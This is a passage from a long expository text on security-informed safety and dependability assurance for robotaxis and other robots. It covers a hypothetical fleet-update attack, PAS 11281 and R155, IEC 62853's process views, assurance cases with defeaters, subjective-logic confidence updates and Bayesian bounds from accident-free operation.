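The company's engineers find the cause in two hours and write a correction, but the attacker's code also makes the cars reject new updates, so technicians have to visit each one. At 20 minutes a car, 40 technicians need nearly 17 hours, plus travel time through the traffic jam. Even if the cars still accepted updates, the engineers couldn't be sure that the supplier's computer was clean. BSI warns that attackers sometimes attack a system and the organisation's ability to respond at the same time.

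Random failures would almost never do this. If each car had an independent one in 1,000 chance of stopping during a rush hour, the company would expect two stranded cars, and would see eleven or more in fewer than one in 100,000 rush hours. That figure assumes the cars fail independently, and an update shared by the whole fleet removes that independence.

A longer trial on the 20 cars would have caught this attack only if it had run past the Friday, and an attacker who knows the company's habits can set a later date. Keeping a tenth of the fleet on the previous version would have left 200 cars running, but with whatever flaws the update repaired. The company could instead design the car so that a door controller can't stop it in a dangerous place. BSI recommends this kind of separation. Where separation is impossible, it says engineers should treat the less critical component as safety-related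 too.

### Changing the process for making changes

The attacker used the robotaxi company's own process for adapting its cars. In TIGARS, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that security changes the open-systems approach in two ways. Adaptation has to deal with hostile events as well as innocent ones, and attackers may target the change infrastructure itself, meaning the tools, people and approvals through which changes reach a vehicle. That infrastructure must therefore be able to adapt too. Takeyama and Kinoshita likewise recommended that the process for accommodating change in IEC 62853, the standard on open systems, should be able to change in response to new threats.

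For the robotaxi company, this would mean replacing the signing keys, having a second team build the supplier's software independently and compare the results, and perhaps requiring two people to approve each release. But somebody has to approve those changes too, and an attacker who can influence that person can still compromise the process. Since adding another approver only repeats the problem, it is sensible to leave final approval to a few named people, using a key that is kept off every network so that an attacker would have to turn up in person. If the company hasn't settled this beforehand, it will have to do so during the incident.

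### What organisations must show, and keep doing

Security-informed safety means accounting for how security risks affect safety. Security and safety developed separately, with different standards and specialists, and the 2018 code of practice, PAS 11281, was an attempt to join them. In the 2026 edition, BSI roughly divides the work between security staff, who identify the threat, the weakness and possible remedies, and safety staff, who assess the consequences and manage the risk.

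The 2018 edition of PAS 11281, which is advisory, recommends that before release an organisation assess the risk from hacking, deception of staff, substituted parts and physical attack. The organisation should also try to break into the product, have independent people examine the results, and include security in the assurance case, the structured argument that the product is safe enough. After release, it should review that case every year, or more often if threats are changing quickly, and rehearse its response to an incident annually. Staff should assess a suspicious event within 24 hours.

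When Bloomfield and colleagues applied the code to the golf cart, they found that the cart's developers had addressed security only in a preliminary way. They thought this was excusable in a research vehicle, but they also expected industry to find the code challenging.

R155 is binding in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024 (Stroud, 2026, *PAS 11281*). Before approval, a manufacturer must show that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning processes in use for finding and treating risks from development until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. The authority certifies this system separately. The manufacturer must then show that it has assessed the vehicle type against every threat on the UN list, dealt with risks from suppliers, put proportionate protection in place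 and tested it. The authority examines the documents and also tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles in use for attacks and new weaknesses. It must report to the authority at least once a year, confirming that its protection still works, and notify it of modifications that affect cybersecurity. The certificate for the management system lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

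Much of this evidence is about an organisation, which suits a threat nobody can specify in advance. But an authority can verify that a company has a process for responding to attacks more easily than that the process will be quick enough. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of days.

The rule also depends on the manufacturer staying in business. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked a UN working group what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer stops operating and can't meet its continuing duties. R155 also applies only to road vehicles. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists cars, goods vehicles, trailers and some automated quads, so R155 doesn't cover a humanoid like the G1.

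### Patching quickly and testing fully

Once a manufacturer knows about a flaw, security specialists want to fix it quickly, while safety specialists want to know what else the fix will do. Attackers study updates to find the weaknesses they repair, as BSI notes, so releasing a patch can increase the danger to every vehicle that hasn't installed it yet. But a hurried patch can introduce new faults.

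Bloomfield and colleagues measured such an effect in a neural network that sorts computer-network traffic into clean and malicious sessions. They trained it on about 400,000 sessions, retrained it on twice as many, and tested both versions on 170,603 others. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions (under half a percent) that the first version had classified correctly. An attacker might be able to exploit any of these new errors.

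This was not a robot, but the researchers described how the problem might appear in a vehicle that measures distance with both a camera and a laser sensor. The camera's network might happen to compensate for a weakness in the laser, and retraining could make the network better overall but remove that compensation. The researchers hadn't tested this, but found no evidence to rule it out.

A simple calculation shows how long testing should last. Suppose that an untested patch would cause 8 injuries through its own faults, and that each day of testing halves this number. Suppose also that leaving the flaw open costs c injuries a day. After t days of testing, the expected total is

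c × t + 8 / 2ᵗ

| Days of testing | Injuries from the patch | Total if c = 1 | Total if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 20.5 |

If c is 1, the company should test for two or three days. If somebody publishes a working attack and c rises to 5, the company should release the patch at once, even though the patch is no better than before. The numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate c because it depends on what attackers decide to do.

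The company can often lower c instead by taking the robots off the busiest streets, reducing their speed or switching off the affected function while the engineers test. This costs money and annoys customers, but it is the only option that reduces the danger from the flaw without rushing the repair. However, an attacker who learns that every alarm halts the service can use false alarms to halt it.

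BSI leaves room for judgement about when to update. The severity of the flaw should determine how fast an update goes out, but nobody should update a safety-related system before assessing the effects. If an organisation delays an update, a designated person should approve the delay, and the organisation should record its reasons and manage the risk in the meantime. Good design makes the choice easier because, for example, if the Bluetooth software runs on separate hardware and can't affect the brakes, engineers can patch it without reassessing the evidence about braking.

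### Openness and secrecy

Safety engineers usually publicise a hazard so that everyone with the same equipment can act, and airlines may ground an aircraft type as a result. Security engineers generally don't disclose a weakness until they have a fix. These habits conflict when a weakness is both a safety hazard and a security flaw.

When Laflamme published his findings about the G1, both owners and potential attackers learned that a stranger nearby might be able to control the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that the software versions said to fix the flaws remained unverified. But if Laflamme had said nothing, owners would have kept relying on a robot they shouldn't have trusted, and another researcher with worse intentions might have found the same flaws.

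BSI's code recommends that companies publish a policy for dealing with outside researchers and give anyone a way to report a problem. It cites the principle that a secure design shouldn't depend on secrecy, but also tells organisations to protect design information that would help an attacker. These are compatible, since a company should build the robot to withstand an attacker who has the drawings and still not publish them.

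Under R155, the manufacturer has to disclose enough for the authority to check its work, and the authority keeps commercially sensitive material confidential. Takeyama and Kinoshita likewise wrote that accountability has to balance transparency against security, privacy and intellectual property. A pedestrian may therefore never see some of the best evidence about whether a robotaxi can resist an attack. She can still find out whether the authority has approved the car and whether it has ever withdrawn a certificate, but she has to trust the authority for the rest.

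## What can be agreed in advance if future behaviour cannot?

A robotaxi company can promise to find out about new road layouts before they open, to keep its cars away until engineers have tested them there, and to compensate anyone the cars harm. It can make these promises even though it can't promise how its cars will behave on a layout that nobody has designed yet. Because the promises concern people and procedures, an outsider can start checking them today by asking who reads the city's notices, who has the authority to withdraw the cars, and where the compensation would come from.

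Engineers usually define dependability as the ability to perform as and when required, which fits poorly when the requirements keep changing. The IEC therefore defines open systems dependability as the ability to accommodate changes in purpose, objectives, environment and performance, and to keep achieving accountability, so that people get the service they expect.

In their TIGARS note, Takeyama and Kinoshita use the label "OK in future" for the claim that a deployed system will keep performing as required. They argue that this claim is about the system's life cycle rather than the system itself. The life cycle runs from the first idea to retirement and includes the work of everyone who designs, runs, repairs and changes the system. The machine still matters, because a procedure for dealing with new junctions cannot protect pedestrians from a car with bad brakes.

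### From a Japanese research project to a standard

The idea came from DEOS, a Japanese research project on embedded systems, which are computers built into other machines. Mario Tokoro, then president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, supervised it. The project started in 2006 and included work on robots and control devices in cars, according to *Dependable Operating Systems for Embedded Systems Aiming at Practical Applications*, a page from its funding agency, JST. DEOS's *About this site* explains that the acronym stands for both "Dependable Embedded Operating Systems" and "Dependability Engineering for Open Systems", and the second name better describes the project's lasting result.

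Earlier research had concentrated on accidental and deliberate faults, but Tokoro's team was more interested in failures that happen because nobody fully understands a large, connected system or because the world around it has changed. The DEOS team believed this incompleteness and uncertainty could not be removed completely. They proposed a process with two cycles, one for adapting a system to new objectives and surroundings and the other for acting at once when something fails. They also proposed software tools to monitor a running system and a record called a D-Case, in which stakeholders write down what they have agreed and why. They wanted each D-Case to contain claims, arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions.

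The project led to two standards. The Open Group, an industry consortium, published one for system architects in 2013, and Sony CSL confirms that it drew on DEOS. According to *開放系総合信頼性の標準化* (Kinoshita, Takeyama and colleagues, 2019), Japan's national committee proposed the other, IEC 62853, in the summer of 2012, and work began the next year. IEC published it in June 2018, over two years later than its usual schedule would allow, partly because the concept was still developing while the committee discussed the drafts.

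Industries usually write a standard after they have some experience to standardise. Here the authors chose to write the standard first, because they thought people needed a framework before they could discuss how much protection is enough and at what cost. Without one, they wrote, discussion easily ends in extremes, such as unlimited responsibility for developers or none at all. TIGARS took up the idea through people who already knew each other. Robin Bloomfield and Yoshiki Kinoshita had chaired the programme of the DEOS Association's *6th Workshop on Open Systems Dependability* (2017), where Bloomfield spoke about automotive safety and security.

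IEC has not revised the standard since. Its catalogue still lists the first edition, with a stability date of 2027, when IEC will have to reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. IEC replaced the general standard on which this one builds in 2024, but in August 2026 the responsible committee's list showed new editions under way only for other standards. A companion document on the risk analysis of open systems was on the committee's agenda in 2019, and IEC reported in November 2023 that it was still at the preliminary stage.

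Applications have mostly been on paper. An annex to the standard works through a smart electricity grid. Okuno, Kinoshita and colleagues, in *Formal assurance case Framework for Open systems dependability (FFO)*, studied in-car and disaster-management systems. The closest to a robot is the fictional parcel service in TIGARS, where the team tried only the part about responding to failures. The standard may also be little known among robot builders, since one stated purpose of IEC's *Dependability and emerging technologies* (2021) was to tell specialists in newer fields that its dependability standards exist.

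### Four process views and one bus lane

IEC 62853 builds on another standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which divides the work of a life cycle into 30 processes. The tasks that help people reach an agreement, for instance, are spread across many of these processes. A process view collects the tasks that serve one concern and states their purpose and expected outcomes, without adding new tasks. IEC 62853 has four process views, and a single change to a city's streets can involve all of them.

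Suppose a city announces in March that it will open a new kind of bus lane in June. Only buses may use the lane when red lights in the road surface are on, but anyone may drive or stop there when they are off. The city's robotaxis can recognise ordinary lanes and painted bus lanes, which are always closed to them, but they have no category for a lane that switches between the two.

*Consensus building* is meant to establish and maintain a common understanding of the system and explicit agreements about it. The parties first need a shared vocabulary, because a manager, an accountant and an engineer may describe the same system in different terms. Before the robotaxi service opened, the company and the city had agreed what counted as a bus lane and how much notice the city would give of changes to the streets. The announcement in March makes part of that agreement obsolete, so they have to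 discuss whether a car may stop to pick someone up when the lights are off but could come on at any moment. They decide that the cars will avoid the lane until the company has tested them, and will then use it only while the lights are off. A car in the lane when the lights come on must leave within 30 seconds.

These talks also help both sides understand that the lane is there to keep buses moving. IEC considers this understanding necessary because no written agreement can cover everything about an open system, and stakeholders must sometimes act outside its terms. If the lights fail during a rail strike, the agreement may not cover this, but staff who understand the lane's purpose can still work out what to do.

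*Accountability achievement* connects each possible breach of the agreement with its consequences. According to Kinoshita and colleagues, the accountable party has to explain the cause rationally and pay for the damage, under arrangements that the others knew about and accepted beforehand. Apologising at a press conference is not enough. A breach counts even if a natural disaster caused it. Here the company agrees to explain every blocked bus within ten days and to pay the bus operator a fixed sum, while the city agrees to answer for lights that show the wrong state. How a court would divide the liability is a separate matter. Accountability achievement begins before a new version enters service, when the company explains these arrangements to the people affected, and resumes after a breach. It gives both sides a reason to keep the agreement and the public some grounds for confidence.

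*Failure response* begins as soon as someone predicts or detects a failure, and aims to keep as much of the service running as possible with the least damage. Because nobody can prevent a cause they haven't thought of, IEC advises identifying the key functions, considering what would follow from losing each one for any reason, and preparing a quick recovery or a backup. The company counts keeping clear of buses as a key function, and prepares a specific response for when a dirty camera causes its loss. For any other cause, remote staff move the car and close the lane to the whole fleet by default.

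In the second week of June, the morning sun shines straight along the street and makes the lights hard to see. A robotaxi stops for a passenger in a lane closed to it, and a bus waits behind it for four minutes. Nobody had foreseen this, so the staff use the default response, and passengers walk to the side streets for the rest of the week. The staff's record of the incident goes to the people who must explain it and to those who must prevent it from happening again.

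*Change accommodation* keeps the system fit for its purpose when requirements, surroundings or objectives change. Either an outside event or a failure can start it. In this story it starts twice, with the announcement in March and the blocked bus in June. The company has to decide in advance who watches for changes and who may approve a modification. IEC applies the term only to changes that require a new consensus, so replacing a worn tyre would not count.

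After the incident, the engineers could retrain the cars' software on pictures of low sun, but the company instead accepts the city's offer to broadcast the state of the traffic lights by radio. The cars now depend on data from the city, so the system's boundary has changed. Everyone therefore returns to consensus building, with new questions about how quickly the signal must change and who is responsible if it is wrong. IEC describes any such agreement as a "provisional snapshot".

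IEC distinguishes this approach from resilience, the term many engineers would use for it. Resilience traditionally means returning to normal operation after a disturbance, but in an open system what counts as normal also changes. For example, until June it was normal for a robotaxi to stop at that kerb at eight in the morning, and the company has no reason to restore that. Newer definitions of resilience include adapting to change, and IEC acknowledges that they share its goal, but it puts more emphasis on consensus and accountability. A fleet that reroutes itself around every obstacle may be highly resilient even if nobody outside the company has agreed to the new routes.

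### The life cycle as a workflow

The DEOS life cycle model turns these activities into a workflow with precise rules. *A Modelling Approach for System Life Cycles Assurance* (Kinoshita, Kinoshita and Takeyama, 2019) sets out its mathematics, which uses a kind of Petri net (a diagram in which tokens sit in places and move through transitions). Here, a transition is a stage of work, such as development, and a token is an artefact, such as a specification or a software release, together with evidence about it.

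Each place has a condition P and accepts only pairs (a, e), where a is an artefact and e is evidence that a satisfies P. A stage of work turns such a pair into another, (b, f), where f is evidence that the new artefact b satisfies the next place's condition, Q. For the robotaxis, a might be the agreed rules for the new lane and b the software that follows them. If Q is "has passed the tests with the lights on and off, and has the safety manager's approval", then software without her approval cannot enter the place from which the company releases it. Several of these pairs, called tokens, can move at once, which suits a company that has to restore its service after a failure while developing a better version.

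The evidence can include an expert's judgement or an official's approval, so the model can establish that the safety manager signed, but not that she read the test report first. Takeyama and Kinoshita mainly wanted the rules written precisely enough that stakeholders could examine and agree on them with little room for misunderstanding, rather than to automate decisions.

Two years after TIGARS, Kinoshita, Takeyama and Morita (2022) presented a revised model, OSD-LCM, in *総合信頼性ライフサイクルモデルOSD-LCMの概要*. It replaces the tokens with "issues", which are folders containing all the records for one version of a system. After a failure, the issue splits into two copies. In the bus-lane case, one copy would describe the fleet that is back on the streets but barred from the lane. The other, with a problem report attached, would go through consensus building and development. The company would delete the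 first copy when the improved version entered service.

The revised model also has a procedure for surprises. Before operation begins, the team lists as many kinds of event as it can and marks each as a failure, a change or normal. Incoming data that fit none of these go to a person, who decides what has happened and is responsible for that decision. The team then updates the lists. Data that look normal also go to a person if a staff member feels that something is wrong. Sun glare would get onto the lists this way, but only if somebody noticed the problem, and the first sign might be a complaint from a bus driver.

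The older model took little account of changes in staff. A robotaxi service may well outlast the team that designed it, and when the team breaks up, the reasons for its decisions are often lost. People also avoid reopening earlier work because getting approval is so laborious. The revised model therefore divides the life cycle into phases, from planning to live operation, each with a named person responsible. Going back to an earlier phase is an expected part of the work, so staff have less reason to hide the need for it.

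### The evidence framework and the deployment platform

In 2020, Takeyama and Kinoshita were planning two aids for companies that wanted to put this into practice. One, the *evidence framework*, would specify which documents a company should keep and what each must contain. They meant to derive it by linking three standards. IEC 62853 connects its outcomes to tasks in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15289 connects those tasks to documents. Following these links would identify the documents needed to show each outcome.

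The *deployment platform* was more ambitious. Each system would carry a short rating, such as (D4, S4, P3, I4), representing a set of dependability requirements. Trade groups would write detailed profiles for each rating, and authorities would certify the profiles. Each operator's evidence would be online and connected to live data from its machines. Anyone authorised to see it could check at any time whether a fleet still conformed, which would be far more useful to a city than a three-year-old certificate.

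Part of the evidence framework survives. In the 2022 model, Kinoshita and colleagues base the contents of the folders on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15289, which lists 95 kinds of record. Their worked example is a small electricity grid. The platform seems to have remained a plan. In 2026, IEC listed three process standards for system dependability, none of which defines such ratings or profiles.

### Does a good process lead to good results?

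A company could follow every step above, with the right meetings, explanations and payments on record, and still run a poor service whose cars blocked a bus every sunny morning. Some members of the standards committee raised a similar worry, objecting that the draft had no quantitative criteria of the kind found in failure analysis. Kinoshita and colleagues replied that nobody knows how to do quantitative analysis for many such systems, and that the standard is meant to offer the best available qualitative method for those cases. They admitted that not everyone was convinced.

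Their broader answer is the argument Takeyama and Kinoshita repeated in TIGARS, that assurance is never perfect, so dependability ultimately has to rest on accountability. They assume engineers will still do all they can to prevent failures. An explanation and a payment can largely make up for a blocked bus, though not for a death. The size of the payment matters a lot, because if blocking a bus costs the company $50 and avoiding it costs $80, a company that cares only about money will keep blocking buses and paying. An outsider could usefully ask how the process handled earlier changes, such as how long the company took to respond to the last ten new road layouts.

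Under IEC, people are expected to act beyond the written agreement when necessary, yet they are accountable for breaching it. Suppose the lights are on and a remote operator moves a robotaxi into the bus lane to let an ambulance past. She has acted on the shared understanding but broken a rule. Unless the parties agree beforehand to protect such reasonable judgements, staff will learn to do only what the document allows.

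The standard is also expensive to apply because it is generic, so each company has to work out what it means for its own service. Bloomfield and colleagues called the number of detailed requirements "enormous" and thought the standard would be hard to apply in the car industry at that time. Takeyama and Kinoshita advised concentrating on one level, such as the service or its implementation, or on one technology, such as machine learning. They expected worked examples and industry-specific versions to lower the cost for later projects.

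Working through the levels one at a time is sensible, but agreements made at only one level cover only part of what can go wrong. At the service level, the robotaxi company could discover, without examining any software, that it needed a rule about picking people up in the new lane. But it would have missed the glare, which is a problem with the camera.

The hardest objection is that the people affected by an agreement have unequal power over it. IEC defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", so somebody has to decide which interests are important. IEC's examples of stakeholders include users, developers, suppliers and regulators, but not people who merely share the street. In the bus-lane talks, the company has lawyers and data, and the city can refuse permission. Cyclists who used the old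 lane may not hear about the talks until June, and their silence could be mistaken for consent.

The standard's definition also calls for a process that tries to take account of everyone concerned, and the standard extends accountability to society in general. Takeyama and Kinoshita wanted regulators to encourage companies to join a shared evaluation system and share information. In the 2022 model, Kinoshita and colleagues ask the people present at the planning stage to anticipate, as best they can, what stakeholders who join later would accept. That is better than ignoring later stakeholders, but a company guessing at cyclists' views has an interest in guessing that they don't mind. The city can correct for this by inviting the cyclists in March and refusing to sign until it has heard them.

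## How can a claim about future behaviour be argued and measured?

The city has little reason to trust the robotaxi company's promises about bus lanes and compensation until an outsider can check them. The usual tool is an assurance case, a structured argument that a claim about a system is true, with evidence and stated assumptions. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

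*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. If the claim is that a robotaxi stops at red lights, and the evidence is a log of 4,000 simulated junctions where it stopped, the argument has to explain why simulated junctions are a good guide to real ones.

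The claim that a system is "safe enough" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so engineers break it down in steps. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step, based on a study of real safety cases. *Concretion* makes a claim more precise, for instance by turning "safe enough" into "fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers". *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent, such as a simulated car in place of a real one. *Calculation* works out a value, and *evidence incorporation* attaches a document at the bottom of the argument. Each step needs a side claim to justify it, such as the claim that the parts of a decomposition cover the whole.

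Change often weakens a safety argument by making its side claims and assumptions false. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, reproduce a standard example in which a control system is acceptably safe because its engineers have dealt with every identified hazard. The argument depends on the assumption that they have identified all the hazards. This may stay true for years for a factory arm behind a fence, but a robotaxi company can be fairly sure that it will be false within a year.

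### A branch for the future

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore put the claim that a vehicle will remain trustworthy in its own branch of the case. The robotaxi company might word this claim as "the service will remain safe enough for the next twelve months". Leaving accountability aside, the company could support the three sub-claims about change as follows.

| Sub-claim | Evidence available today | Reason for doubt |
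|---|---|---|
| Staff will detect the changes that matter | How long they took to learn of the last ten new road layouts | The city announced all ten |
| The agreed response will be adequate | Test results for earlier corrections, and how many needed a second correction | The reviewers used the same simulator as the engineers |
| Staff will carry it out correctly | Release records, and a daily check of the software version in each car | The check doesn't cover new instructions to remote staff |

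All this evidence is about how the company handled earlier changes, so the branch needs a side claim that next year's changes will be no harder than last year's. For example, coping with ten new bus stops doesn't show that the company can cope with a tram line.

Confidence in the whole argument is also lower than confidence in each sub-claim. If the city is 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims for a typical change, and the three are independent, it should be about 86% confident that the company will handle that change properly. The probability that the company handles ten such changes without a mistake is only about 21%. Most mistakes would only delay a bus, but high confidence in the whole branch requires much higher confidence in each sub-claim.

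### Recording the doubts

The last column of the table lists defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. If staff missed a street closure last March, that rebuts the claim that they detect changes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it is false. If the city always telephones the company before a closure, the staff may never have detected one themselves, though they might be able to.

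Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case. They thought existing cases had served traditional systems well but were failing on autonomous systems driven by machine learning. In their approach, engineers look for defeaters systematically and record how they handled each one. They can find new evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt and explain why. They may also build a counter-case, which argues that the system does not have the claimed property.

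TIGARS used an early version of these ideas, including a way to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed the measure in 1952. If P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and P(E | not C) the probability of seeing it when the claim is false, the degree of support is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

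Suppose the company runs a drill to test whether its staff notice a changed junction, and a good team would pass 95% of the time. If the company announces the drill, a poor team might pass 80% of the time, so a pass gives support of only 0.09. If the drill is a surprise and a poor team would pass 10% of the time, a pass gives support of 0.81. The probabilities are guesses, but estimating them makes the company consider how a poor team would perform, which people tend to forget when they believe in their own team.

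A determined critic can always think of another doubt, so engineers need a rule for when to stop looking for doubts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the rule in Assurance 2.0 as "practical indefeasibility". Roughly, engineers may stop when they can't think of any credible new information that would change the decision.

### Keeping the case current

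An assurance case describes a system on a particular date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that engineers mostly maintain these cases by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. Engineers also tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects, so they redo work unnecessarily.

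ENTRUST, which Radu Calinescu and colleagues developed in the 2010s, was an early attempt to automate this for software that reconfigures itself. Engineers write the stable parts of the argument before deployment and leave gaps for evidence that depends on the configuration. When an underwater vehicle loses a sensor, for example, its software checks a mathematical model of each possible new configuration, chooses one that meets the requirements, and adds the result to the assurance case. This works if the engineers have modelled the possible configurations beforehand, but there is no such model for a neural network that has just learned an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

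Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed a framework that covers a system's whole life, including later updates. Their example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one limit, and stops and waits to be retrieved if the radiation passes a higher one. Before deployment, engineers use model checking to verify the robot's design and to calculate the probability of outcomes such as a flat battery.

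Claims in the case have labels that record which assumptions need monitoring, the lowest acceptable confidence (0.95, for instance), and how much effort new evidence would take. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence falls below that minimum, the framework marks the claim as reopened. After an update, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and produce new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones. A new battery might reopen the claim that the robot can finish its patrol, but not the claim about the order of its stops.

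They have built only the part that applies before deployment. Their tool automatically regenerates some of the argument when the probability calculations change, but engineers must still link the other model-checking results by hand. Yan and colleagues automated more of the work and tried it on a mail-delivery robot and on a screw-removing robot that adapts when it finds a new type of screw. When the software model changes, their tools rerun the proofs and insert the results into the case.

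But if the requirements change, a person has to rewrite them. When the pharmacy in the earlier example hired grocery robots to carry insulin, the software stayed the same, so nothing would have prompted these tools to run. The proofs also apply to a model of the software, so somebody still has to show that the real robot behaves like the model.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A safety performance indicator is a quantity measured in operation and compared with a threshold to show whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of accidents. Leading indicators, such as how often a camera loses sight of a lane marking, can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

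A single probability is a poor way to record what such indicators reveal. A company might give a claim a probability of 0.5 because it has no evidence, or because it has a thousand results in favour and a thousand against. Subjective logic separates these situations by using three numbers that add up to 1. If r observations support a claim and s count against it, then

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

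uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence. With a thousand results supporting the claim and a thousand against it, uncertainty falls to about 0.001, and belief and disbelief are equal at just under 0.5.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) applied this to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The software found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%) in tests, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty below 0.001. They added some uncertainty because the test data might have been poor. In a driving simulator, they updated the claim after every ten camera frames, counting a frame as a violation if the software missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.

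Their update first adds the new observations to the old ones, then penalises violations by moving some of the belief into disbelief. Suppose the robotaxi company applies a simple version to the claim that its cars read the bus-lane lights correctly. In this version, the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief calculated from the latest ten readings alone. The company starts with six good test results.

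| Latest readings | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six good tests before launch | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 correct | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 8 correct, 2 violations | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 10 correct | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 10 correct | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

After the two violations, the company has 24 correct readings out of 26, which would give a belief of 24/28, or 0.86, without a penalty. The latest ten readings on their own have a disbelief of 2/12, so the penalty moves a sixth of the belief to disbelief, leaving belief at 0.71. This is equivalent to counting the two violations as six. The company then needs five clean sets of ten readings to bring belief back to 0.89, compared with one set without the penalty.

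In Herd and Heinemann's simulations, belief dropped sharply when the software missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief then recovered slowly. Uncertainty fell throughout. A drive without violations strengthened belief. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it produced little evidence.

The choice of indicator matters more than the formula. Software that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief in it would keep rising. Frames with no cones in range also count in its favour, so a long drive on an empty road would increase confidence in cone detection. Missed cones can be counted in the simulator, where every cone's position is known, but not by a real car. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds.

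The penalty also makes the result hard to read as a probability. In the simple version above, after a thousand correct readings, two violations in ten readings would cut belief from 0.998 to 0.83. Herd and Heinemann deliberately gave up some agreement with standard probability theory to get a faster reaction. Their belief figure is therefore useful as an alarm but unsuitable for pricing insurance.

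### What a safe period is worth

An assessor can use the robot's own record to get a figure that does behave like a probability. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how much confidence a period without accidents should add. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with prior probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. She normally has to assign a prior probability to every possible failure rate, which she can rarely justify. The paper's conservative version requires only one number from her and assumes the worst about everything else.

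Suppose the design and testing of a driverless mining lorry justify a probability of 0.9 that it has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let x be the probability that it still gets through a year without an accident. Before the lorry starts work, the probability of a safe first year is

0.9 + 0.1x

The assessor doesn't know x. In the worst case it is zero, so she can guarantee only 0.90. If the first year passes safely, the probability of a second safe year is the probability of two safe years divided by the probability of one:

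(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This equals 1 when x is 0, because such a fault would already have caused an accident, and also when x is 1, because such a fault never causes one. The worst case is in between, where the derivative is zero. This gives x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so x = √90 − 9, or about 0.487, and the expression is 0.974. If the assessor thinks x could take several values, the result can't be lower, because the average of x² is never less than the square of the average of x.

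One safe year therefore raises the guaranteed minimum probability of a second from 0.90 to about 0.97, and cuts the largest possible risk from 10% to 2.6%. If P is the prior probability that there is no dangerous fault, the guaranteed minimum after one safe period is 2√P / (1 + √P).

The guarantee weakens as the assessor looks further ahead. After one safe year, the guarantee for the next five years as a whole is about 0.94. A growing fleet completes the driving covered by that guarantee sooner. If a factory adds lorries at a steady rate, their total driving grows with the square of time, so after the first year the fleet will complete five times that year's driving in another 1.45 years.

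Companies can still use this to expand in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggested that aircraft certification can work similarly. Nobody can show in advance that a new aircraft model will fly safely for decades, but at first people only need confidence in a few aircraft for perhaps six months. If those aircraft fly safely, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet over a longer period.

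A single accident caused by the lorry's design would show that it has a dangerous fault, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable for a machine that should never have an accident, or for the early months of a robotaxi service. But robotaxi software is too complex for anyone to give a probability of 0.9 that it has no dangerous fault. An assessor can instead give a probability that its accident rate is below a very low limit, and the calculation then holds approximately for short periods.

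The conclusion still depends on that first number, which may be badly wrong. Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certifiers made a mistake. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of such assessments failing badly.

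### After a move or an update

The calculation for the lorry assumes that the lorry, its software and its use all stay the same. Suppose its first safe period was a dry summer and the next will be a wet winter. In the worst case, it has a fault that never causes an accident in summer but always does in winter. The guarantee is then

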